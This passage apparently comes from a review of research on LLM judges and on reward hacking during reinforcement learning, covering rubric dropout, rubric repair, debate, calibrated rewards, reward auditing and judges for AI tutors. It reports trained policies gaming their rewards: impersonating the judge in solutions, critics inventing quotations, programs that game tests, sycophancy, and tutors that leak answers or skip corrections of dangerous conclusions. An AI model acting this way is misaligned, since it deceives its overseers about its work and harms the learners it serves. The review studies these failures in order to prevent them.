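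Agreement with people matters more than whether two models are related, but it has to be measured on the trained policy's answers. When there are few human labels, a relationship between the models is still a useful warning sign, because related models are more likely to share preferences.

### What to disclose about the judges

Readers can interpret a policy's score only if they know what role each judge played. A developer should name every model, with its version, that provided rewards, wrote rubrics, chose checkpoints or prompts, or gave the final scores, and say how these models are related to the policy and to each other. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), for example, states that gpt-oss-120b was used only to evaluate the policies. This rules out direct training on the evaluation judge, but that judge could still share errors with the judges used in training.

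The judge's instructions matter as much as which model is the judge. Su's two judging prompts differed in length, examples and sampling settings, and Su saw reward hacking with only one of them. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested how rewording safety rules without changing their meaning affects four safety judges. GPT-5.4-mini was the least affected with one set of rules and the most affected with another. The paper proposes recording such weaknesses in a "Judge Card" made for the exact rules that a benchmark uses. Developers should therefore publish the full prompts and rubrics, and say whether the judge was given a reference answer.

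The most useful figures to report are each judge's scores before and after training, with all judges scoring the same answers, along with the number of prompts and a margin of error. Publishing the answers lets other people read them or rescore them later with better judges.

A judge's agreement with people needs a point of comparison, because people also disagree with each other. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) examined judges on three software engineering benchmarks and recommends reporting a human rater's agreement alongside the judge's, measured in the same way. In one case, GPT-4 seemed to agree with the pooled human ratings better than people agreed with each other. Its lead shrank when the comparison was instead with how well a person outside the pool agreed with those same ratings. The paper also recommends reporting agreement separately for answers on which people agree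 and answers on which they don't, and continuing to have people review the disputed answers.

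## Training methods that reduce overoptimisation

Comparing judges before and after training can reveal overoptimisation, but only once the run is complete. Other methods change the training so that the policy gets less reward for exploiting the judge. KL penalties, ensembles and judges that must answer the question themselves before grading all do this to some extent. An exposure audit can rule out a weak judge before training starts. Developers can also change the criteria, give the judge more information, change how its verdict is converted into a reward, or retrain it as the policy changes.

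### Hiding part of the rubric

Many rubrics contain general criteria, such as that an answer should be well organised. A policy that learns to open every answer with a neat bulleted summary can satisfy such a criterion on every prompt, whatever the content. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes this strategy less reliable by hiding a random part of each rubric at every training step. The idea comes from dropout, the standard technique of switching off random units of a neural network during training so that the network can't depend on any one of them.

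The judge still checks all the criteria, but the reward counts only those that remain:

reward = Σ mₖwₖsₖ / Σ mₖwₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, sₖ is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 if not, and mₖ is 1 if the criterion counts at this step and 0 if it is hidden. For example, if four criteria have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and an answer meets those with weights 4 and 1, its full reward is 5/10, or 0.5. Hiding the criterion with weight 3 raises the reward to 5/7, or 0.71, while hiding the one with weight 4 lowers it to 1/6, or 0.17. All the answers in a GRPO group share the same hidden criteria, so their rewards remain comparable. At least three criteria always count, and the method needs no extra calls to the judge.

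Hiding criteria makes the reward noisier, mostly for answers that owe their lead to a single criterion, but on average the same answers still come out ahead. Suppose one answer leads its group by 4 points on one criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four. If each criterion has a 50% chance of counting, both leads average 2 points, but their standard deviations are 2 and 1. Exploits of a single criterion should therefore spread more slowly than broad improvements. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

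They trained Qwen3 policies of three sizes on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the policy's answers to questions from other benchmarks, which came with their own rubrics. Claude costs 20 times as much, so they used it only for these checks. Without dropout, Claude's score for the largest medical policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's rose to 72%. The table gives Claude's average score from step 400 to step 600.

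| Policy and subject | No dropout | About 30% hidden | About 50% hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

With half the criteria hidden, the gap between the two judges shrank from 37.2 to 29.5 points for the largest science policy, but only from 40.3 to 38.4 for the largest medical one. It grew slightly for the smallest medical policy.

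The medical gains may be no larger than the variation between training runs. Almost every figure in the table comes from a single run, but Yang and colleagues trained one policy twice, the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with half the criteria hidden. One run scored 26.2, which is the figure in the table, and the other scored 23.1, about the same as without dropout. The science results are more convincing because dropout helped at every model size, by up to 7 points.

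Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. Claude's score for the largest science policy fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria hidden. The peaks were about the same height, so a developer who can run regular checks with a stronger judge would gain more from stopping training at the peak than from dropout. Hiding 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than hiding none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that matters.

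Dropout works less well when criteria are near-duplicates. If three criteria state the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, all three are hidden together only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and hides each group as a unit. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six settings, but the 2.8-point gain comes from the setting with repeated runs, and averaging those runs reduces it to less than 1 point.

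### Repairing rubrics before training

Dropout can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RubricArmor, a method for finding missing criteria before training begins. A language model writes an answer that meets every criterion in the rubric but fails at the task. For example, a rubric that asks only for the capital of France would give full marks to an answer that names Paris and places it in Asia.

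An attack succeeds if the judge gives the answer full marks and a second model, which isn't given the rubric, confirms that the fault is real and serious. A third model then revises the rubric. The revision is accepted only if the flawed answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model approves the change. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds in a row without an accepted revision.

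The researchers tested the rubrics by having a judge use them to choose between pairs of answers with known labels. Averaged over nine sets of pairs, the judge was right 77.1% of the time with RubricArmor, 74.0% with the best rival method and 70.1% with unrepaired rubrics. RubricArmor's accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults instead of writing out a flawed answer. Repair hardly lengthened the rubrics, so the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them.

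They then trained three policies with 3 to 7 billion parameters on rubrics for 2,000 user queries. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers with those of a reference model, RubricArmor raised the smallest policy's length-corrected win rate from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the best other method and 18.2% for unrepaired rubrics.

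This is only indirect evidence of less reward hacking. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge in training and GPT-4.1 graded the trained policies, so the two may share errors. The corrections for length and style make padding an unlikely explanation for the gains, but they don't rule out other exploits. By default, the same model also serves as the attacker, the reviewer and the model that confirms faults, so any fault it can't detect will stay in the rubric.

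### Letting a critic argue against the answer

Debate training is based on the idea that a judge may overlook an error in a long solution but recognise it once another model points it out. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where an LLM judge supplies the reward). They trained one model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, to act both as a generator that solves maths problems and as a critic that argues the solution is wrong. A weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads the solution and the critique and decides whether the final answer is correct. It gives eight verdicts, and if six favour the generator, the generator receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

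In the debate and judge-only runs, the judge never saw a reference answer and did not change during training, and the researchers used the answer key only to measure the results. Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% with the judge alone and 77.3% when the answer key supplied the reward. Debate closed 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key. The published 99.9% probability that debate is better overstates the certainty of this 2-point gain because, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

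The more useful result is that accuracy stayed near its peak with debate, whereas it declined with the judge alone. To see why, Kenton and colleagues tracked how well the judge told right answers from wrong ones, using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The judge accepts TP right answers and FP wrong ones, and it rejects TN wrong answers and FN right ones. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and one that guesses at random has an MCC of about 0. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right, and a judge accepts 70 of those and 5 of the 25 wrong ones. Its MCC is 0.73. If the policy then learns to get 20 of the 25 wrong answers accepted, the MCC drops to 0.19, even though the average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.90.

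With the judge alone, the MCC fell steadily while the reward rose, but the MCC stayed stable for much longer with debate. The policy trained without a critic learned to insert comments into its solutions that impersonated the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The generator trained with debate didn't show these habits, though it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

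Debate also gives the critic a reason to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they leave little room to explain a subtle error. The standard prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training it rarely did, because it received more reward when the judge ruled against the generator.

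Debate doesn't reliably protect the judge. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, the critic often invented quotations and the judge believed them. Letting the generator reply to the critic nearly restored the normal judge's accuracy. They also cite a concurrent experiment, on easier problems with a different model, in which debate raised accuracy but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

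When the judge compared two solutions to the same problem and rewarded the one it preferred, the policy hacked this reward faster than the ordinary one. This happened even though a correct solution might be expected to expose the faults in a wrong one. Kenton and colleagues explain that the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness, and that pairwise comparison trained the policy towards those preferences more efficiently. The judge also had to reward one of the two solutions even if both were wrong. This was a preliminary test without held-out problems, but it is evidence against assuming that a judge is harder to exploit when it compares answers than when it grades them one at a time.

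### Calibrated probabilities as rewards

Agnihotri and Kapoor change how the judge's verdict becomes a reward. Their judge doesn't write anything. It assigns probabilities to the options "correct" and "incorrect", once with each option first, and they average the two results to cancel any preference for the first option. They then adjust the average p with a formula known as Platt scaling:

reward = σ(a · log(p / (1 − p)) + b)

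The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the result back into a probability. Fitting a and b to 1,024 labelled maths answers from four other models gave a = 1.04 and b = −0.56. A raw probability of 0.9 then becomes 0.85, and 0.5 becomes 0.36. The paper presents calibration as needing about a hundred labels, but the training runs used all 1,024.

Their policy did as well on a standard maths test as one trained with the answer key, but the experiment doesn't show that calibration was the reason. They also built a second judge from the same base model, with the same prompt and adjustment, and read its verdict from the probabilities it gave to the next token. This judge was less well calibrated. Its probabilities differed from the actual share of right answers by 0.141 on average, compared with 0.074 for the main judge. Yet its policy scored 75.5%, compared with 76.8% for the main judge's policy,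 and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.5 to 3.1 points. Training with random rewards gave 72.8%, so the policy did learn from both judges' rewards.

Neither judge overrated the policy's answers on average at any point in the 100 steps. Since the less calibrated judge wasn't hacked either, the runs can't show whether calibration prevents hacking. Calibration alone may not be enough, because Platt scaling with a positive *a* never changes the order of the answers. If the judge ranks a convincing wrong answer above a right one, it will still do so after scaling.

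Calibration keeps a judge's slight preferences slight, provided the training algorithm doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. It also makes drift easier to detect, because a developer can label a small sample of the policy's current answers and compare the share that is right with the average reward. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on hard problems, this check would have shown that the rewards had become too high. Right answers earned 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, a much smaller gap than the answer key's 1 and 0. They propose recalibrating on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems but have not yet tried it.

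### Detecting exploits inside the reward model

A reward model may process an honest answer and an exploit differently even when it gives them the same score. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, use this difference to train a detector. They first train a "hacker" and an "auditor" together. The hacker is a policy rewarded for scoring highly without being detected. The auditor is a small classifier that uses the reward model's internal activations to estimate the probability A that an answer is genuine.

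The auditor's examples of genuine answers are ones that people preferred, checked with a measure suited to the task. Its examples of exploits come from the hacker. To qualify, an answer has to score higher than the preferred answer to the same prompt, and its activations have to differ from those of the rejected answer in another direction than the preferred answer's do. After this stage, an ordinary policy trains on the reward

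R × A^γ

where R is the reward model's score and γ sets how severely suspicion lowers it. In one test, the reward model gave genuine answers 0.91 on average and exploits 0.89, while the auditor gave them 0.89 and 0.21. With γ = 2, these averages give rewards of 0.72 and 0.04. The formula assumes positive scores, since multiplying a negative score by a small number would raise it.

Beigi and colleagues tested the method on three known kinds of reward hacking. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B. The fourth column gives the results when they retrained the reward model on the hacker's answers instead of using the auditor.

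| Measure | Before training | PPO | PPO with KL penalty | Retrained reward model | Auditor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 53.8% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 261 | 184 | 157 |
| Programs that game the tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 43.7% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Programs that pass held-out tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 34.8% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

The last row is the best evidence that the policy improved, because it depends on running the code. GPT-4 decided which programs gamed the tests. Even with the auditor, the share it flagged was nearly five times as high as before training.

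Beigi and colleagues attribute the auditor's advantage to constant monitoring and call retraining the reward model a one-time fix. But they also freeze the auditor before the final training, so a long enough run might produce exploits that it misses. An auditor trained on sycophancy was barely better than chance at detecting gamed programs, so each new kind of exploit may need its own hacker. The method also requires access to the reward model's activations, which rules out judges available only through another company's service.

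### Retraining the judge on the policy's newest answers

As training changes the policy, its answers become less like the ones the reward model learned from. The direct remedy is to label the new answers and retrain the reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four rounds of this process. In each round, the current policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, a 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled them in place of people, and a new, small reward model was trained on the labels. The policy was then trained against the new reward model.

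Gold scores rose from round to round, but most versions gained little after the third. This fits Gao and colleagues' formula, under which the benefit should grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Every version still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth round.

Training each round's reward model on the labels from all rounds so far worked far better than using only the latest labels. It also takes more compute each round, because the data accumulates. Over four rounds, the reward models process ten rounds' worth of data instead of four. Restarting the policy from the original model each round was reliable but threw away earlier progress, while policies that continued from a later version often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

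Updating a reward model can improve its accuracy only briefly. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) found that each update sharply raised the reward model's agreement with expert judgements of the policy's current answers, but that agreement fell sharply within a few hundred steps. It declined much less for a judge trained on full written traces instead of scores. A developer who retrains therefore has to keep collecting labels or choose a judge that stays accurate for longer.

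Some methods don't need new labels. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a method in which the reward model sorts the policy's new answers into good and bad examples, leaves out the unclear ones and trains on the rest. This may sharpen distinctions that the reward model already makes. But if it strongly overrates an exploit, it would train on that exploit as a good example, with no outside signal to correct the error. Wang and colleagues likewise warn in their survey of reward hacking that a policy and judge that adapt to each other can settle on a new form of reward hacking that is harder to detect.

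### How the methods compare

| Method | What it needs | How the trained policies were graded | Largest policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rubric Dropout | Rubrics with many criteria | LLM judge from another family | 8B |
| RubricArmor | A model that can find and confirm faults | LLM judge from the training judge's family | 7B |
| Debate training | A capable critic with a word limit | Answer key | Gemini 2.5 Flash class |
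| Calibrated rewards | Labelled answers and access to the judge's probabilities | Answer key | 1.7B |
| Reward auditing | The reward model's activations and verified good answers | Held-out tests for code, partly LLM judges elsewhere | 8B |
| Retraining the judge | New labels in every round | The reward model that supplied the labels | 0.4B |

Only LLM judges graded the policies trained with Rubric Dropout and RubricArmor, the two methods designed for open-ended answers. The evidence for Rubric Dropout is somewhat stronger, because its evaluation judge, Claude, came from a different company than its training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and its researchers tracked both judges' scores throughout training. A constant bias in Claude can't explain why its scores fell while GPT-4o-mini's rose. Dropout could still lead to answers that Claude happens to prefer.

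The effects of debate and calibrated rewards have been better measured, but only on maths problems with an answer key, where a developer could have trained on the key instead. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one when no answer is objectively right. Testing this would require blind human ratings of essays or advice from policies trained with and without a critic, sampled at several points in a long training run.

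## Judges of teaching and of feedback to students

Teaching is harder to judge from text than an essay or a piece of advice, because its aim is what the student can do later without help, and the judge sees only a dialogue or a comment on the student's work. If a tutor gives the answer away and the student repeats it, the dialogue looks successful, but the student may fail the same question a week later. A tutor who lets the student struggle may seem less helpful in the dialogue but teach the student more.

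Researchers can't easily wait for that later test during training. One training run for the maths tutor in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) took about two days and used roughly 16,000 dialogues, each of which needed a reward. Researchers therefore use language models in place of students, and often LLM judges in place of teachers.

### Rewarding a tutor when a simulated student succeeds

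In that study, the tutor is Qwen2.5-7B and the student is Llama-3.1-8B, which solves the problems only about 25% of the time on its own. After a dialogue of at most 16 turns, the student writes eight full solutions with the dialogue still in view. The solve rate is the share of these that match the answer key, so this part of the reward doesn't involve an LLM judge.

The rest of the reward does. Qwen2.5-14B reads the whole dialogue under two different prompts, twice each. One prompt asks whether the tutor revealed too much. The other asks whether the tutor was brief and natural and let the student do most of the talking. The tutor pays a penalty λ unless all four verdicts accept the dialogue:

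reward = solve rate − λ · (1 if any verdict rejects, otherwise 0)

Using several judges was meant to avoid overfitting to one of them. But a single model, from the same model family as the tutor, produces all four verdicts, so the verdicts probably share many errors.

The size of λ determines when a tutor earns more reward by giving the answer away than by holding an acceptable dialogue. Suppose a tutor that states the answer gets a solve rate of 1, and the judge always detects the leak. The reward for leaking is then 1 − λ. With λ = 0.5, this is higher than the reward for an acceptable dialogue after which the student solves the problem less than half the time. With λ = 1 or more, it is never higher. If the judge misses a share m of the leaks, the average reward for leaking is 1 − λ(1 − m), which equals m when λ = 1. With λ = 1 and a judge that misses 40% of leaks, leaking therefore earns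 more on every problem where an acceptable dialogue gives a solve rate below 40%.

The table gives the results on 500 new problems. Gemma3-27B judged whether the tutor had leaked the solution. The last column is the average score from the MathTutorBench benchmark's reward model for teaching quality, which was not used in training.

| Tutor | Rise in solve rate (points) | Solution leaked | Teaching score |
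| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% | −2.8 |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% | 2.7 |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% | 3.2 |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% | 3.6 |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |
| Judge's verdicts only | 7.6 | 3.4% | 3.9 |

With no penalty, the tutor learned to solve the problem for the student. The student's solve rate rose to about 60%, close to the tutor's accuracy of 66%, as would be expected if the student mostly copied. This is reward hacking of an automatic check, because the answer key was correct but matching it was poor evidence that the student had understood anything.

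The tutor in the last row, trained only to satisfy the judge, rarely leaked but helped the student less than the untrained model had. Each reward limited the harm done by the other. With λ = 1.5, leaks can explain at most about 4 of the 21 points gained, if Gemma counted them correctly. The results don't change smoothly with λ, so small differences between neighbouring rows are probably due to chance.

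Gemma comes from a different model family than the training judge, so it can correct errors specific to Qwen. But it used the same prompt to look for leaks, so it can't correct a poor definition of a leak. Neither judge prompt contains the correct answer, so a judge also has to notice the tutor's mistakes on its own.

One of the dialogues that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present as good teaching shows how easily people miss such mistakes too. A student pressed the square-root key instead of the square key and got 9. The number entered must have been 81, so the correct key would have given 81², or 6,561. The tutor wrongly tells the student that the answer would have been 81, while claiming not to give the answer away, and then praises the student for repeating it. The solve-rate reward offers some protection here, because it would give the tutor no reward if the student went on to answer 81.

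Even a correct solution isn't evidence of learning in this set-up, because the simulated student is tested on the same problem with the dialogue still in its context, and its weights never change. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that measuring learning would require a delayed test of whether students can apply what they learned. They did not test the tutor with real students.

### A rubric with eight dimensions

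*PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge a much larger role. The training judge scores each complete dialogue on accuracy, avoiding leaks, completeness, cognitive load, Socratic guidance, prompting students to reflect, adapting to the student, and emotional support. It is a Qwen3-32B model fine-tuned on 803,000 examples labelled by Gemini-3-Pro. Unlike the judge in the previous study, it sees a reference solution, along with a description of what the simulated student knows.

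A dialogue that stops before the teaching is complete gets zero in every dimension. Otherwise, the average score in each dimension is rounded to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, so that tiny differences don't count. The scores in each dimension are then normalised within a group of eight dialogues, as in GRPO, and the tutor's reward for a dialogue is the average of its normalised scores across the eight dimensions. Normalising before averaging prevents a dimension with widely spread scores from dominating the others.

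Without a length penalty, reinforcement learning raised the training judge's score from 81.5 to 88.6 out of 100, but the average dialogue grew from 6.8 to 16.7 rounds. Chang and colleagues then added a small penalty. A dimension score of 0.9 becomes

0.8 + 0.1 × 0.98^(extra turns)

where the extra turns are counted from the shortest completed dialogue in the group. Ten extra turns lower the score only to 0.88. Yet this penalty cut the average dialogue from 15.0 rounds to 6.9, and the overall score rose slightly, from 92.1 to 92.9. Normalisation probably explains the large effect. If all eight dialogues round to 0.9 in some dimension, length is the only difference left, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies it. The extra rounds had evidently not been necessary for a high score, although the scores for guidance and adaptation fell by 3 to 5 points when the dialogues became shorter.

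Chang and colleagues checked the finished tutor with another judge, Gemini-3.1-Pro, and with experienced teachers who compared dialogues without knowing which tutor had produced them. In the table, a tie counts as half a preference.

| Tutor | Training judge | Gemini-3.1-Pro | Teachers' preference for PEARL over this tutor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (before training) | 79.6 | 69.1 | 66.5% |
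| PEARL | 92.9 | 84.2 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 91.8 | 85.7 | 42.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 93.9 | 90.4 | 41.2% |

PEARL's improvement over the starting model is fairly well supported. It was 13.3 points with the training judge and 15.1 with Gemini-3.1-Pro, and the teachers also judged PEARL better than the starting model. But the training judge overrated PEARL relative to GPT-5.1, placing it slightly ahead when both Gemini-3.1-Pro and the teachers placed it behind. For accuracy and Socratic guidance, PEARL's gain was less than half as large with Gemini-3.1-Pro as with the training judge.

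Gemini-3.1-Pro, which Chang and colleagues call independent, may judge teaching by similar standards to the training judge, because an earlier model from the same family labelled the training judge's data. The teachers' verdicts are therefore the more valuable check. However, the dialogues they compared involved simulated students, and nobody measured what real students learned.

The study also tested how often judges agreed with teachers on 300 pairs of dialogues. The training judge agreed on 82.0%, GPT-5.1 on 78.3% and Qwen3-32B without fine-tuning on only 54.7%. The training judge's agreement fell to 69.3% on the quarter of pairs that Gemini-3.1-Pro scored as closest. Reinforcement learning compares several dialogues by the same tutor about the same problem, and many of those will be close, so the lower figure is probably a better guide to how reliable the reward was.

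The MathTutorBench reward model agreed with the teachers on 50.7% of pairs, about the rate expected by chance. This casts doubt on the teaching scores in the λ table, which come from the same model. The test may be somewhat unfair to the model, because Chang and colleagues had it compare whole dialogues, whereas Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used it to score single replies.

### Giving away the diagnosis and agreeing too readily

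*ClinTutor-R1* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two clear cases of reward hacking by a tutor that leads a group of medical students through a patient's case, as a senior doctor does on a ward round. Both arose in early trials, which used general rewards for educational quality. In one, the reward emphasised whether the group reached the correct diagnosis, and the tutor learned to announce the diagnosis early. The students then had no reason to examine the evidence or argue about it. The maths tutor trained without a penalty had learned the same shortcut.

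When the reward instead emphasised friendliness, the tutor became too agreeable. It sometimes softened or left out a correction after a student had drawn a dangerous conclusion. He and colleagues do not report how often it did either.

The final reward combines fixed rules for format with an LLM judge that applies a rubric. The rubric covers the quality of the questions, the tutor's analysis of each student and of the group, and medical accuracy and safety. If an answer fails seriously on safety or structure, −15 replaces its whole reward, so it can't make up the loss by scoring well on other criteria. Early in training, 8% to 12% of answers received the −15, and the share later fell below 2%.

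He and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign that the tutor had learned the safety limits. A tutor that had learned to get unsafe advice past the judge would produce the same fall, so an evaluation by GPT-4.1 is better evidence. In that evaluation, the tutor scored 8.26 out of 10 for medical safety with the veto and 6.92 without it. Its scores for teaching strategy and for managing the group were almost the same in both cases, so a developer could not have detected the difference in safety from those two scores alone.

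He and colleagues also tested the tutor on errors that an agreeable tutor might let pass. In 300 simulated cases, they gave one of four students a false belief, a premature diagnosis or an unsafe plan. The student admitted and corrected the error in the next turn 88.5% of the time with this tutor and 81.5% of the time with GPT-4o. The students were language models, which may accept correction more readily than people do.

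Three medical educators rated the tutor 8.73 out of 10 and the model it was trained from 6.38. In a separate study, 200 medical students used the tutors and rated these two 8.61 and 5.67. This is the only tutor study here that involved real students. They rated the quality of the session, how natural it felt and whether they would recommend the tutor, but they were not tested on what they had learned. A friendly tutor that avoids corrections might also get high ratings on these questions.

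### When encouragement pays better than teaching

Rewarding engagement can displace learning even without an LLM judge. *Pedagogical Safety in Educational Reinforcement Learning* (Olukola and Rahimi, April 2026) simulates a Python course with 27 concepts. The tutor is a small program, not a language model, and it chooses among eight actions, such as giving a hint, setting an exercise or encouraging the student. Formulas determine how each action changes the simulated student's engagement and mastery, and the reward is calculated from these changes.

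The researchers compared four tutors, each in 30 sessions of 150 actions. The mixed reward weights mastery at 0.5, engagement at 0.3 and the suitability of the action at 0.2. Mastery runs from 0 to 1 and is averaged over all the concepts. Encouragement raises engagement more than any other action but adds nothing to mastery.

| Reward | Share of actions that were encouragement | Gain in mastery, average student |
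| --- | --- | --- |
| Engagement only | 25.8% | 0.013 |
| Mastery only | 1.9% | 0.018 |
| Mixed | 32.6% | 0.012 |
| Mixed, with constraints | 12.2% | 0.017 |

The tutor with the mixed reward encouraged students even more often than the one rewarded only for engagement. The weights are misleading because the two quantities have different scales. Encouragement can raise engagement by 0.8, which the program multiplies by 3 and then by the weight of 0.3, giving 0.72. A typical teaching action raises mastery by about 0.01, which the program multiplies by 100 and by 0.5, giving 0.5. Encouragement can therefore pay better than teaching although mastery has the larger weight. (The paper's own explanation gives 0.24 for encouragement, which leaves out the factor of 3.)

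The constrained tutor had to follow the order in which concepts build on each other and keep the average difficulty of its last ten actions above a minimum. These constraints reduced the researchers' index of reward hacking from 0.317 to 0.102, partly by definition, because the index counts violations of the same minimum difficulty. The tutor rewarded only for mastery scored 0.105 without any constraints, but a real tutor can't observe mastery directly.

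Olukola and Rahimi's simulation assumes that encouragement teaches nothing, which they describe as a worst case. Real encouragement may keep a struggling student working. The differences in mastery between the mixed and constrained tutors were also not statistically significant. The simulation shows how a reward for engagement can go wrong, but it can't show how much learning real students would lose.

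### Who checked the tutors

The studies differ in how much of the reward came from an LLM judge and in who checked the result.

| Study | Training judge | Reward without an LLM judge | Evaluation judge | Are the judges related? | Teachers or real students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | Simulated student's answers, checked against a key | Gemma3-27B and a separate reward model | Different families, but the same prompt for leaks | Neither |
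| Chang and colleagues | Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on Gemini-3-Pro's labels | Length penalty | Gemini-3.1-Pro | Yes, through the labels | Teachers, in blind comparisons |
| He and colleagues | LLM judge with a rubric | Format rules | GPT-4.1, with Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 on 100 cases | Unclear | Three medical educators and 200 medical students, who gave ratings |
| Olukola and Rahimi | None | Formulas for engagement, mastery and suitability | None | Not applicable | Neither |

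### How far judges agree with students and teachers

Written feedback on students' work raises the same problem. In September 2026, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues published *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?*, which compares LLM judgements with ratings by 321 first-year high-school students in Japan. The students answered biology questions, then rated each comment on their answers from 1 to 3 on six criteria, including how easy it was to understand. A language model had written the comments in six styles, such as comprehensive, encouraging or focused on keywords.

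Six LLMs then predicted how students would rate the same comments. Across the 36 combinations of style and criterion, the rank correlation between the predictions and the students' average ratings ranged from 0.06 for the smallest model to 0.64 for GPT-5. Individual students' ratings were much harder to predict. The correlation was around 0.1 for many of the models when they had no examples of a student's earlier ratings, and the best result with six examples was 0.48.

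Almost all the large errors were ratings that were too high. Furuhashi and colleagues found 92 cases in which at least two models rated a comment more than a point too high on some criterion. Of these, 34 involved the comprehensive style, 16 the style that spells out every step, and only 5 the keyword style. The models also overrated comments full of arrows and symbols. Some models' justifications for a high rating cited a match with the teacher's explanation, although the models had not been given any such explanation.

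Students' ratings don't measure learning either, and they may differ from teachers' ratings. Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues compared the two in *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (July 2026). Their systems commented on language errors in 20,255 drafts by 1,899 university students learning English. Half of the students never opened the comments. Those who did could click like or dislike, and four experienced teachers rated a sample of the comments.

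Teachers rated comments that students liked 4.12 out of 5 on average and comments that students disliked 3.83, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is weaker evidence that teachers and students disagree than the number of drafts suggests, because the comparison used only 295 comments and students clicked dislike on fewer than 50 in the whole study. The comparison could easily have missed a real but modest link between teachers' and students' ratings.

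One of the three systems filled in fixed templates, while the other two had GPT-4o write the comments. In the sample used to compare teachers with students, only 41% of the template comments explained what was wrong and why, compared with at least 98% of GPT-4o's. Teachers rated the template comments about a point lower than GPT-4o's, but students liked 90% of the template comments they reacted to, compared with 93% and 95% for the other two systems. Coyne and colleagues conclude that teachers and students judge different aspects of quality.

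LLMs can also agree with teachers about a grade while giving a different kind of feedback. Zhao, Jiao and Xu (2026), in *Beyond Score Accuracy*, compared three LLMs with university instructors on 3,041 answers to computer science questions. The LLMs' scores correlated with the instructors' at about 0.8. But on the weakest answers, which the instructors had scored 0 to 2 out of 10, the instructors pointed out a misconception in 31.5% of their comments, compared with 5% to 7% for the LLMs. The LLMs praised 47% to 57% of these answers, compared with 22.6% for the instructors.

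The study may exaggerate the gap because Zhao and colleagues detected misconceptions by searching for words such as "confus" and "incorrect", and because the instructors' comments were more than twice as long as the LLMs'. Still, length doesn't explain why the LLMs wrote praise and general suggestions in their shorter comments instead.

The LLMs also gave separate scores for coverage, reasoning and terminology, but these were so closely correlated (0.82 to 0.99) that they contained little more information than a single score. A reward that averages several such scores may therefore work like an overall impression, even if it looks like a detailed rubric. Chang and colleagues' judge, however, did distinguish between at least some dimensions, since accuracy rose while guidance fell when they added their length penalty.

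### What optimising for these judgements would favour
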